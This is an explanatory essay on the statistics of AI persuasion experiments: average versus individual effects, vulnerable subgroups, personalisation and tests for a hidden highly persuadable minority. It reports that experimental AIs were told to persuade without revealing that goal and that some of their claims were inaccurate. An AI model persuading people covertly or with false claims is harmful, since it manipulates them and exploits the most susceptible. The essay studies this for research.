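# Vulnerable subgroups and uneven effects in AI persuasion experiments

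## How AI persuasion is measured and what an average leaves out

In AI persuasion experiments, people talk with an AI system instructed to change their minds, usually about a political question. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The main result is nearly always the average change in opinion that the conversation caused, measured in points on an opinion scale.

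An average effect doesn't show whether some people are much easier to persuade than others. The usual candidates are people who know little about the subject, trust AI a great deal, or have few others to talk to. If they make up a small share of the sample, the average effect can be modest even if a few participants change their minds almost completely. Testing for this starts with the same experiment but requires extra tools.

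### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025 for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (the Levers study). The study covers 19 LLMs and 707 political issues, and its design is typical of the field.

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, an online panel of people who have signed up to take paid surveys. Each participant saw a stance on one randomly chosen issue, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants then answered three questions on a 0–100 scale: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether it would have good consequences. The answers were combined into an attitude score, where 100 means full agreement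 with the stance. Participants also wrote a few lines explaining why they felt as they did.

The software then randomly assigned most participants to a persuasive AI, which was instructed to win them over to the stance, to push them further if they already agreed, and not to reveal that persuasion was the goal. The software also randomly picked the model and one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or presenting many facts. In about half the conversations it gave the model personal details about the participant, which made little difference. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a harmless topic (dogs, cats, working from home, e-books or phones), but in the first study a fifth of the group read a short non-political text instead.

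Participants had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. The persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

Why have a control group at all, when everybody has a score from before and a score from after? Because people's answers drift. Someone who clicks 40 may click 47 ten minutes later without having heard a single argument, and writing out your reasons for a view may shift it a little too. The control group drifts in the same way, so Hackenburg and colleagues compare the two groups' scores *after* the conversation. The earlier score comes in only to make the comparison more precise. In symbols, they fit

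$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta Y_i^{\text{before}} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is person *i*'s attitude afterwards, $T_i$ is 1 for the persuasive AI and 0 for the control condition, and $\tau$ is the average difference between the two groups, in points, which the study reports as the persuasive effect.

The average effect across the Levers conversations was 9.4 points, excluding the first conversation of the first study, which used a separate set of ten issues. This figure averages over models, strategies and issues as well as people. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by about 1.2 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by about 11.8. So a participant who moved a long way may have been easy to persuade, or may have been assigned a more persuasive model.

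Other experiments vary the design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human persuaders, including four world debating champions. It uses text dialogue and notes that most evaluations so far have done the same. These experiments all take place in paid surveys. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute's summary of the Levers study, warns that nobody knows to what extent people would sit through such conversations voluntarily.

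### How many people is 76,977?

The Levers study reports 76,977 participants, the sum of its three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), but many people took part in more than one. Hackenburg and colleagues count 42,357 unique people, based on Prolific account IDs. They had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, because the first study alone included two rounds of chat.

Repeat participation hardly matters for the average effect, since each study randomly assigned its participants afresh, but it matters a good deal for claims about individuals. If one person in a hundred were extremely persuadable, the Levers data would contain about 420 such people, not 770. Several conversations with one person also reveal less about how people differ than the same number with different people. And returning participants were not quite naive, because each study ended with a debriefing explaining that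 the AI's job had been to persuade them.

### Average, individual and subgroup effects

The *individual effect*, written $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, is the difference between a person's attitude after the persuasive AI and the same person's attitude after the control condition. Researchers cannot observe it because no one can go through both conditions at the same moment with a fresh mind. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) describes causal inference as a missing-data problem because observing one of the two outcomes rules out observing the other.

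The *change score*, which is the attitude after the conversation minus the attitude before it, can differ from the individual effect. A participant who goes from 40 to 60 has a change score of 20. But if the same participant would have drifted to 47 after a chat about cats, the individual effect is 13. Researchers can calculate the change score from the data, but not the individual effect.

The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects, and here randomisation comes to the rescue. The two groups differ only by chance, so the control group's mean can stand in for what the treated group's mean would have been:

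$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0]$$

This step needs three assumptions, which *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* sets out. Everyone must have some chance of being assigned to either group, one person's assignment must not affect another person's answers, and the recorded outcome must correspond to the treatment the person received. A survey that people take alone at a screen meets the first two. The third needs more care because it also requires the treatment to be one thing. *Causal Inference* (2025) stresses that a treatment should not have ambiguous versions, and "a persuasive AI" in the Levers study covers 19 models and eight strategies. The software chose among them at random, so the average is still meaningful, but it is the average for that particular mixture.

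A *subgroup effect*, or conditional average treatment effect, is the same comparison within a set of people who share some trait, $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$. In the Levers study, for example, participants who initially disagreed with the stance moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall. A subgroup effect is still an average, so it doesn't show how effects vary within the subgroup.

A *moderator* is a trait with which the effect varies. Researchers have to record it before the conversation, since the conversation could change the answer. For example, people who have just lost an argument to a chatbot may well report a different level of trust in chatbots. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses prior support for a cause as a moderator in two analyses. The first splits participants into supporters and everyone else, and the second estimates how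 the effect changes across the full range of prior support.

A moderator need not cause the difference in persuasion. The experiment randomly assigns conversations, not traits, so if people who trust AI change their views more, the reason may be the trust, their age, their schooling or something nobody asked about. Trust would predict who changes their views equally well either way, but a campaign to lower trust in AI would protect no one if trust were only a marker of something else.

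### The same mean from different people

Here are three imaginary groups of 100 people. In each case the figures are true individual effects, which no real experiment could see.

| What the persuasive AI does | Sum of movements | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people move 4 points | 400 | 4 |
| 5 people move 80 points, 95 do not move | 400 | 4 |
| 60 people move 10 points towards the AI's stance, 40 move 5 points away | 600 − 200 = 400 | 4 |

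An experiment that reported only the mean would give the same result for all three groups. In the first, nobody's opinion has changed enough for a friend to notice. In the second, five people have gone from firm opposition to firm support (they must have started at 20 or below for the scale to fit a shift that large). In the third, the AI has pushed 40% of its audience away from the view it argued for. The mean doesn't show how these changes were distributed, and a bigger sample only makes the estimate of the mean more precise.

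*Causal quartets* (2023) presents four plots with the same average effect of 0.1 but different patterns: a constant effect, a little variation, a lot of variation, and occasional large effects. A second set of four plots, with the same average, shows effects that depend on a trait. In one of these, the effects are large in the middle range of the trait and small at either end. A straight line fitted to that pattern could be nearly flat, so researchers who look for moderators this way could miss it.

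A mean shift of 9.4 points implies that at least 9.4% of people moved towards the AI's side, since nobody can move more than 100 points. It rules out very little else. The mean would be about the same if 12% of people moved about 80 points and the rest stayed where they were. Few researchers would expect that pattern, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

The *tail*, the small share of people whose individual effects are far above the average, also adds very little to the mean. If 1% of people move 50 points further than everyone else, the mean rises by half a point. In the first Levers study, the estimate for GPT-4o was 8.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range that the data leave plausible) from 7.93 to 8.93. A tail of that size would therefore shift the result by about the margin of error, even in one of the most precisely measured conditions in this literature.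 And a mean half a point higher wouldn't be evidence of a tail, since it could also result from everyone moving half a point more.

An average also leaves out how the persistence of effects varies between people. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This could mean that most people kept a bit over a third of their shift, or that a bit over a third of people kept all of it and the rest returned to their original views.

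### Two senses of "vulnerable"

People use the word "vulnerable" for two different things here, and an experiment of this kind measures only one of them.

In the first sense, a vulnerable person is someone whose opinion shifts more than other people's. For example, a man who has never thought about rail fares might shift 30 points after a conversation that shifts most people 5. He would be vulnerable in this sense even if his life went on exactly as before and he was no worse off.

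In the second sense, a vulnerable person is someone whom the same change in attitude harms more. Two women might each move 10 points towards the view that their prescription drugs are unnecessary, when one takes hers for mild hay fever and the other takes hers to prevent seizures. An attitude scale would record the same shift for both, although the second woman would be in more danger if she stopped taking her drugs.

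Subgroups can shift by the same amount and still face very different risks, so a study that finds equal movement has not found equal risk. Outcomes closer to behaviour help somewhat. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, for example, includes a donation among its measures, which costs the giver something. How the shift came about may matter as well, but a ten-point change looks the same on the scale whether good evidence or pressure produced it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing experiments do not track how often models use manipulative cues, or whether those cues go along with changes in belief.

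### Why knowledge, trust and isolation

Of the traits that might make people easier to persuade, low knowledge has the most theory behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues find that LLMs persuade best when they pack a conversation with checkable claims, and they connect this to an "informational (quasi-Bayesian) mechanism", in which people update more on subjects they know less about. Suppose your view is the average of *n* pieces of information you already hold, and the AI adds *k* new ones that all support its position. Your view then moves a fraction $k/(n+k)$ of the distance towards that position. If *k* is 5, close to the 5.6 claims in an average Levers conversation, someone who starts with 5 pieces of information moves half the distance, and someone who starts with 45 moves a tenth of it. But a person who knows very little may not follow a dense argument or care enough to try, in which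 case the new information won't change their view.

Findings about knowledge also depend heavily on how a study defines it. The Levers questionnaire used two multiple-choice questions, on how many members the UK Parliament has and how often voters elect them. A person could answer both correctly without knowing anything about a policy issue such as net zero.

Trust in AI may affect persuasion because participants can check almost nothing in nine minutes and must decide how far to believe the AI. If so, people with high trust should accept false claims as readily as true ones, and about 19% of the AI's claims in the Levers study were rated inaccurate. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests whether attacks on ChatGPT's political neutrality make it less persuasive. These attacks are something people have just heard about the AI, and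 a lasting disposition to trust such systems may work differently. The Levers study measured that disposition with a single 0–100 item on whether the participant generally trusts "new AI technologies like ChatGPT".

Most people who come away from a chatbot with a strange new opinion will eventually mention it to someone who may challenge it. An isolated person goes without that correction and may also spend more time with the chatbot. Both effects develop over weeks or months, after and between conversations, so a single nine-minute chat followed immediately by an opinion question is poorly suited to detecting them. The Levers questionnaire had no questions about isolation or loneliness.

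## Deciding which kind of difference between people matters

People can differ in how much a message persuades them and in which messages persuade them most. With *size heterogeneity*, the same message persuades some people more than others. The idea that low knowledge, high trust or isolation makes people easier to persuade is about this kind of difference. With *rank heterogeneity*, the ranking of messages from strongest to weakest changes from person to person. An experiment that is good at detecting one kind of difference can miss the other completely.

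Here are two imaginary populations, each made up half of type A and half of type B. The figures are points of attitude change.

| Population | Person | After message 1 | After message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size heterogeneity only | A | 2 | 2 |
| | B | 20 | 20 |
| Rank heterogeneity only | A | 10 | 0 |
| | B | 0 | 10 |

In the first population, B moves ten times as far as A, but knowing everyone's type wouldn't help a persuader, because the mean moves 11 points whichever message each person gets. In the second population, sending everyone the same message moves the mean by 5 points, while sending each type its best message moves it by 10. Yet neither type there is more persuadable than the other, because A and B both move 10 points after the right message and not at all after the wrong one.

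In symbols, let $\tau_m(x)$ be the average effect of message *m* among people with trait *x*. The most a persuader can gain by choosing a message for each type, rather than sending everyone the best single message, is

$$G = E[\max_m \tau_m(X)] - \max_m E[\tau_m(X)]$$

which is 11 − 11 = 0 in the first population and 10 − 5 = 5 in the second. Now suppose that each effect is the message's strength multiplied by the person's susceptibility, $\tau_m(x) = a_m s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is never negative. The strongest message is then strongest for everybody, and *G* is zero however unequal people's susceptibilities are.

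The two kinds of difference also call for different precautions. If size heterogeneity is large, the same people are at risk from every persuader, so protecting them means identifying them. Almost anyone may be at risk from a persuader with enough personal data if rank heterogeneity is large, so restricting access to that data would help.

### What personalisation experiments can find

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the AI's arguments. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial attitude score and written explanation to the model's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which included further details about the participant, such as age, gender, education, ideology and party. Finally, they built a scoring model that picked the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies at each turn. In a random half of cases, they gave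 the scoring model the same kinds of details.

Across all methods and studies, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, whoever it was talking to, added 2.29 points over a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, about five times as much as personalisation.

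Hackenburg and colleagues infer from the small gain that their results support theories in which people differ little over theories in which they differ a lot. They say personalisation depends on people responding differently to different messages, which is close to the definition of rank heterogeneity. The small gain is therefore evidence against large differences of that kind, but not against large differences in how strongly people respond.

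Suppose that a fifth of the participants know little about politics and move 30 points, while everyone else moves about 3. The mean is 8.5. If personalisation makes every conversation 5% more effective, the mean rises by 0.43 points. It would rise by the same amount if everyone had moved 8.5 points to begin with, even though that population has no very persuadable minority.

The experiment compared models that were given details about a participant, including scores for political knowledge and trust in AI, with models that weren't. It could therefore show whether an AI is more persuasive when it is told that someone has low political knowledge, but not whether such people change their views more than others do. Its results don't show that these traits hardly matter.

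The 0.43 points may understate rank heterogeneity. The formula for *G* assumes a perfect match between person and message, but a real model has to predict what will work from a few personal details. If it predicts badly, the gain will be small even if people differ a great deal. The comparison group also didn't receive a uniform message. Those participants talked with a model too, and it could respond to the objections they raised. The 0.43 points therefore measure what having personal details in advance adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. Those details might add more to a leaflet.

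Because the software assigned the eight persuasion strategies at random, researchers could test this more directly by ranking the strategies separately among people with low and high knowledge. If fact-heavy argument ranked first in both groups, the best strategy wouldn't depend on knowledge, whatever the models had done with the personal details. Researchers could also use the same data to check whether people in one group changed their views more under every strategy.

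Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a larger benefit from personalisation. In their experiment, 900 people debated online for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant, on topics such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned each person a side to argue. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

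Compared with a debate between two humans without personal data, debating GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%). The relevant comparison for rank heterogeneity is between GPT-4 with and without the data, and that difference was just statistically significant (P = 0.04). The point estimates imply odds about 49% higher with the data than without.

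Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, though, and an estimate that barely reaches significance in a sample this small is often too large. The debates may also have favoured tailoring more than the Levers conversations did. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments, while a Levers model could make a couple of dozen claims and let the participant respond to whichever ones they found convincing. Either this difference or chance might explain some of the gap between the two studies.

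The debates provide little evidence about how much the size of the persuasive effect varies between people. Salvi and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than human opponents in every demographic group, but this doesn't show which group is easiest to persuade. They also had no control group that skipped the debate. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to shift towards the side they had been told to argue, so a change in someone's score partly reflects the effect of arguing a case.

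Earlier work on tailoring fits the Levers result better. Hackenburg and colleagues place two papers among the research that found limited, context-dependent or no evidence of an effect: *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) and *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* by Tappin and colleagues (2023). The first is now mostly of historical interest, since a preprint was out in 2023, before GPT-4o existed. Microtargeting means choosing messages for narrow groups or individuals, so both papers are about the gains from matching. A null result in either would rule out large rank differences on the traits used for targeting, but it would be consistent with any amount of size heterogeneity.

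Hewitt and Tappin studied the ranking of messages directly in *Rank-heterogeneous effects of political messages* (2022), using survey experiments on 59 videos. This requires a large set of messages, because an experiment with one message and a control group has nothing to rank. Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), draws on large survey experiments across several elections and policy issues. He found that one message may be many times as effective as another with the same goal, but the subgroup differences predicted by theories of tailoring were "at best unreliable", with mixed results from issue to issue.

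Two messages can differ greatly in effect even when everyone responds to each one in the same way. If message 1 moves everyone 2 points and message 2 moves everyone 10, a campaign should send everyone message 2.

### The case that people respond alike

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that political information changes people's minds, and that it moves Democrats and Republicans in the same direction by similar amounts. The two groups start far apart and finish about as far apart as they began. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to Coppock's profile on the website of EGAP, a political science research network.

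Coppock's 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* distinguishes two versions of its thesis. In the strong version, information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock calls this "trivially easy" to falsify. If Democrats move 3 points and Republicans 5, a big enough experiment will detect the difference, even if it has no political importance. In the weak version, information may affect groups by different amounts, but it doesn't cause backlash by moving one group forwards and another backwards. He mainly defends a version between the two, in which responses are similar in size across very different groups, including young and old, black and white, and people with more and less education.

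One of his examples is an experiment with a newspaper article in which the US senator Rand Paul argued for a 14.5% flat tax. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby ran it on about 1,000 online workers and on a separate sample of policy professionals, showing the article to only some people in each group. Among those who didn't read it, Democrats and Republicans differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale in the first sample and by about 2.5 points in the second. In both samples, reading the article moved both Democrats and Republicans between half a point and a full point towards the flat tax.

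An experiment like this can detect size heterogeneity only if the researchers compare the right groups. If 5% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans were extremely persuadable and everyone else hardly moved, the two parties' averages would still move in parallel, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the 5%. The experiment can't detect rank heterogeneity, because it used only one article.

The political scientist Jamie Druckman makes a related point in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book. Psychological theories of persuasion predict that responses vary with people's ability and motivation to think an argument through, but Coppock explores neither. These are close to the reasons low knowledge might matter. In the same discussion, John Sides wonders whether Democrats moving two or three times as far as Republicans would still count as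 persuasion in parallel. A threefold difference would be a major finding for anyone looking for vulnerable groups.

The largest single test of the idea used political ads. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential election. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers showed some people current campaign ads and others a car insurance ad. The campaign ads moved opinions of the candidates by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Independents were no easier to move than partisans, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere.

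That is evidence against large differences in effect size by party and by state, the only viewer traits that Coppock and colleagues tested. They say they left out others, including interest in politics, personality and "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys thinking things through), because they had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

They also found that effects on candidate favourability differed when they split each ad's effect by party and battleground state (P = 0.0002 in a test for identical effects). They estimate the true standard deviation of these effects at 0.15 on the five-point scale. This is small in absolute terms, and they rightly stress that even the largest effects would be modest, but it is three times the average effect. It combines differences between ads with differences between viewers, so it doesn't show how much the viewers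 alone contributed.

Their test of partisan matching comes closest to testing for rank heterogeneity. Pro-Democratic ads moved Democrats by 0.106 and Republicans by 0.039, while pro-Republican ads moved Democrats by −0.026 and Republicans by 0.048. The side an ad took seems to have mattered for Democrats. However, the two kinds of ad had opposite goals, and no campaign would send its supporters an ad for the other candidate, even if it worked better. A Democratic campaign would compare its ads' effects on Democrats and Republicans, 0.106 and 0.039. This is a difference in size, and with standard errors of 0.027 and 0.036 it could easily be due to chance.

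This carries over to AI conversations less than it might seem. The ads could have had similar effects on everyone partly because their average effect was so small. If nobody moved away from an ad's side, an average of 1.2 points means that at most about 2.5% of viewers moved 50 points or more. The same calculation with the Levers average of 9.4 points allows up to 19%.

### Room to move

Some differences in effect size come from the response scale itself. Someone who already agrees with a stance at 90 out of 100 can move at most 10 points toward it, while someone at 20 can move up to 80. In Levers, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among initial opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a machine-learning model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, and found a similar gap there, with an average effect of 15.9 points overall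 and 26.1 among initial opponents.

Opponents may show larger effects in these figures because they have further to go, not because they are more susceptible than other people. The ratio of the two effects is almost the same in both cases, at 1.62 and 1.64, as one would expect if everybody moved a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. For example, if opponents started at 24 on average and the whole sample at 53 (both numbers are made up), moving a fifth of the way to 100 would give 15.2 points for opponents and 9.4 overall.

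A difference in starting positions can make a trait look like a cause of vulnerability. Suppose people with low knowledge start at 50 and people with high knowledge at 75. If everyone moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, the low-knowledge group moves 10 points and the high-knowledge group 5. Low knowledge appears to double the effect, although two people who start in the same place would move equally far regardless of knowledge.

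Adjusting for the earlier attitude in the usual way doesn't solve this, because the standard model assumes one effect for all starting points. Researchers need to let the effect vary with the starting attitude as well as with the trait $X_i$:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta Y_i^{\text{before}} + \lambda X_i + \gamma\, T_i Y_i^{\text{before}} + \delta\, T_i X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is the change in the effect for each extra point of initial agreement, and $\delta$ is the difference the trait makes to the effect among people with the same initial agreement. In the made-up example, $\delta$ would be zero.

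The unadjusted difference is the right one for predicting who will move furthest on this issue, because people with low knowledge move 10 points and the others 5. Researchers need the adjusted difference to find out whether low knowledge makes people more susceptible in general, because the unadjusted one could disappear or reverse on an issue where the same people start at 75.

The scale can also distort comparisons when nobody reaches the end of it. In *Conversation Among Critics*, Sides mentions Coppock's point that equal movements in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey. Suppose underlying opinion has no limits and the survey maps it onto 0–100 along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A push that moves one person from 50 to 62 would then move another from 90 to 94 and a third from 10 to 15. Under this model, people in the middle look the most persuadable, whereas under the fixed-fraction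 model the firmest opponents do. A subgroup difference that disappears under a reasonable change of scale is weak evidence that some people are more susceptible than others.

### Why variation between studies is something else

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, often report "substantial heterogeneity", which readers may take as a sign that some people are especially vulnerable. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an $I^2$ of 76%, meaning that 76% of the variation among the estimates goes beyond what sampling error would produce.

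The things that varied were averages, one for each comparison. If people in one study all move 2 points and people in another all move 10, $I^2$ will be high although nobody differs from anyone else in the same study. If two studies each contain 5% of people who move 80 points and 95% who don't move, both averages are 4 and $I^2$ will be near zero. The total variation in individual effects $\tau_i$ has two parts:

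$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau_i) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar{\tau}_s) + E[\operatorname{Var}(\tau_i \mid s)]$$

The average effect $\bar{\tau}_s$ can vary between studies, and effects can also vary among people within a study. A vulnerable minority would show up in the variation within a study, but a meta-analysis of averages contains no information about that variation.

Each average that Hölbling and colleagues pooled was a difference between AI and human persuaders, not an effect of AI persuasion compared with no persuasion. The pooled difference was close to zero (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). To explain the variation between studies, they looked at the AI model, the conversation format and the subject area, which are all features of studies. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with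 this many factors and only 12 estimates may be overfitted, meaning it fits chance patterns in the data.

Comparing whole studies by their participants' traits wouldn't help much in identifying who is easier to persuade. If studies with older samples found larger effects, the older participants might have been persuaded more, or those studies might have used better models or easier topics. Researchers avoid this problem by estimating the difference between subgroups within each study, where everyone faced the same models and topics, and then pooling those differences instead of the studies' average effects.

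## Testing for a hidden group without knowing who is in it

A researcher may suspect that a few people are far easier to persuade than everyone else without knowing what those people have in common. Comparing named subgroups won't help in that case, but the researcher can compare the full distribution of outcomes among people exposed to the persuasive AI with the distribution in the control group. If a hidden group moved a long way, the two distributions should differ in shape.

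### Why a perfect experiment is not enough

Imagine four equally common types of people, who would score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on an attitude scale after a control conversation. An experiment with millions of participants, no dropouts and no measurement error finds that equal shares of people score 30, 50, 70 and 90 after talking to the persuasive AI. Here are two of the possible explanations.

| Score after the control conversation | After the AI, if everyone moves alike | After the AI, if a quarter move a long way |
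|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 (+10) | 90 (+70) |
| 40 | 50 (+10) | 30 (−10) |
| 60 | 70 (+10) | 50 (−10) |
| 80 | 90 (+10) | 70 (−10) |

Both columns contain the same four scores, and the average effect is 10 points in each. Each participant is scored in only one of the two conditions, so we can't tell which control score belongs with which treated score. Adding participants would only let us estimate the same eight numbers more precisely.

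Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, showed that this holds in general. Even an ideal experiment reveals only the average effect, not the median effect or the distribution of effects, unless researchers assume that everyone responds in the same way. When they analysed women's earnings and employment in a social experiment, they got plausible distributions only by assuming a strong positive link between how well a person would do without the programme and how well they would do with it. In the table, the same assumption would favour the middle column over the right-hand one, but nothing in the data would support it.

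### What the two spreads reveal

The data still rule some distributions out. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of outcomes after the persuasive AI, $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation in the control condition, and $\rho$ the correlation between the same person's two outcomes. The individual effect $\tau_i$ is the difference between those outcomes, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau_i) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

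An experiment provides estimates of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ but none of $\rho$. Since $\rho$ has to lie between −1 and 1, the variance can be no smaller than $(\sigma_1 - \sigma_0)^2$ and no larger than $(\sigma_1 + \sigma_0)^2$. Taking square roots gives bounds on the standard deviation of the effects:

$$|\sigma_1 - \sigma_0| \;\le\; \sigma_\tau \;\le\; \sigma_1 + \sigma_0$$

If the two spreads differ, the effect must vary from person to person. But the effect can also vary when the spreads are the same, as Ding, Feller and Miratrix point out in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014). In the right-hand column of the table, the effects have a standard deviation of about 35 points even though the two spreads are identical.

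A narrower spread of attitudes in the treated group is as informative about uneven effects as a wider one. Suppose attitudes in the control condition have a standard deviation of 27 points and the AI moves everyone a fifth of the remaining distance to 100. People who start lower move further, so the treated standard deviation shrinks to 21.6. The lower bound on the standard deviation of the effects is then 5.4 points, which in this case is also its actual value.

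The upper bound is usually too high to be very useful, but researchers can lower it by analysing change scores. Subtracting a person's initial attitude from both of their potential outcomes doesn't change the individual effect. If the standard deviation in both groups is 27 points for attitudes but 16 for change scores, the upper bound falls from 54 points to 32.

Medical researchers already compare spreads in this way. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, use differences in variance between trial arms to look for patients who respond differently. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found significantly different outcome variances between the two arms in 19.7% of studies. Outcomes varied more in the treated arm in 7.2% of studies and less in 12.5%, so testing only for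 a wider spread may miss the more common pattern.

### A hidden 2%

Suppose that the treatment moves 2% of people by 60 points and the other 98% by 8.4, which makes the average effect 9.4, as in the Levers study. Suppose also that change scores in the control group average zero, with a standard deviation of 16 points (a figure chosen for illustration), and that the size of the treatment's effect on a person is unrelated to this ordinary fluctuation.

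The individual effects have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × 51.6², or about 52. If they are independent of the fluctuation, the two variances add, so the treated standard deviation is $\sqrt{256 + 52}$, or about 17.6. This is about a tenth larger than the 16 it would be without the effects, even though two people in every hundred have changed their minds almost completely.

How large must an experiment be to detect that? For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

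$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\kappa_1 + \kappa_0 - 2)}{\left[\ln(\sigma_1^2/\sigma_0^2)\right]^2}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$ are the kurtosis of the scores in each arm, a measure of how often extreme values occur. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives about 900 people per arm. That is well within reach of current experiments. (Comparing two *named* subgroups requires a different calculation.)

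A smaller tail is harder to detect. If 0.2% of people move 60 points and everyone else moves 9.3, the average is still 9.4, but an experiment needs about 80,000 people per arm to detect the tail. The Levers study, with 42,357 unique participants, is far too small. A tail of this size would still include 200,000 people among 100 million users.

Real change scores probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, because many people repeat their earlier answer while a few change theirs a lot. With a kurtosis of 10 in both arms, the required sample sizes are four and a half times as large, at about 4,100 and 360,000 people per arm. A researcher who used the standard formula for normal data would also get too many false positives, because extreme answers make the estimated variances differ more from sample to sample than the formula assumes.

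A wider spread wouldn't prove there is a tail. In the third row of this table, effects vary smoothly around 9.4 with a standard deviation of 7.2, and only about one person in 450 moves more than 30 points.

| Group | Standard deviation of change scores | Change scores above 50 | Expected number among 900 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16.0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| AI moves everyone 9.4 points | 16.0 | 0.6% | 5 |
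| AI's effects vary smoothly | 17.6 | 1.0% | 9 |
| AI moves 2% of people 60 points | 17.6 | 1.9% | 17 |

The last two rows have the same standard deviation, so they differ only in the extremes. The expected counts of 9 and 17 assume that ordinary fluctuation follows a normal curve. If it doesn't, a surplus of very large changes may come from erratic answers, and the researcher has to check how many such changes appear in the control group. The spread in the treated group can also widen because the software assigned people to models of different strength, which is a reason to run the comparison within a single model.

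An unchanged spread wouldn't rule out a tail either. The sum 256 + 52 is valid only if effects are unrelated to fluctuation. A correlation of −0.23 would be enough to bring the treated standard deviation back to 16 and hide the 2%. This is quite possible on a scale that ends at 100, because someone who would have drifted upwards anyway has less room left for the AI to move them.

### A test that uses the randomisation

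The standard F test for comparing variances depends heavily on the data being normally distributed, and Ding and colleagues show that this remains a problem even in large samples. Their own test relies only on a computer having assigned people to groups at random. It starts from the hypothesis that the AI moves everyone by the same amount.

1. Pick a value for that amount, say 9.4 points, and subtract it from every treated person's score. If the hypothesis is true, everybody now has the score they would have had in the control condition.
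2. Shuffle the group labels at random, add 9.4 to the scores of the new "treated" group, and calculate a statistic that compares the shapes of the two groups. Do this thousands of times.
3. Count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value for an effect of 9.4.
4. Repeat the procedure for every value in a confidence interval for the average effect, and keep the largest p-value. With a 99.9% interval, add 0.001 to allow for the chance that the interval misses the truth.

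The last step is necessary because nobody knows the true average effect, and using only an estimate of it can produce invalid results, especially when the data are skewed.

Researchers may choose any statistic, but the choice has a large influence on what they can detect. One option that Ding and colleagues discuss is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions after shifting one of them by the estimated average effect $\hat\tau$:

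$$t = \max_y \left|\hat F_0(y) - \hat F_1(y + \hat\tau)\right|$$

Here $\hat F_0(y)$ is the share of the control group scoring $y$ or less, and $\hat F_1$ is the same for the treated group. In the 2% example the largest gap is about 1.6 percentage points, so this version of the test would need at least several thousand people per arm. The same procedure can use the ratio of the two variances instead, which is much better suited to detecting a small group of extreme movers.

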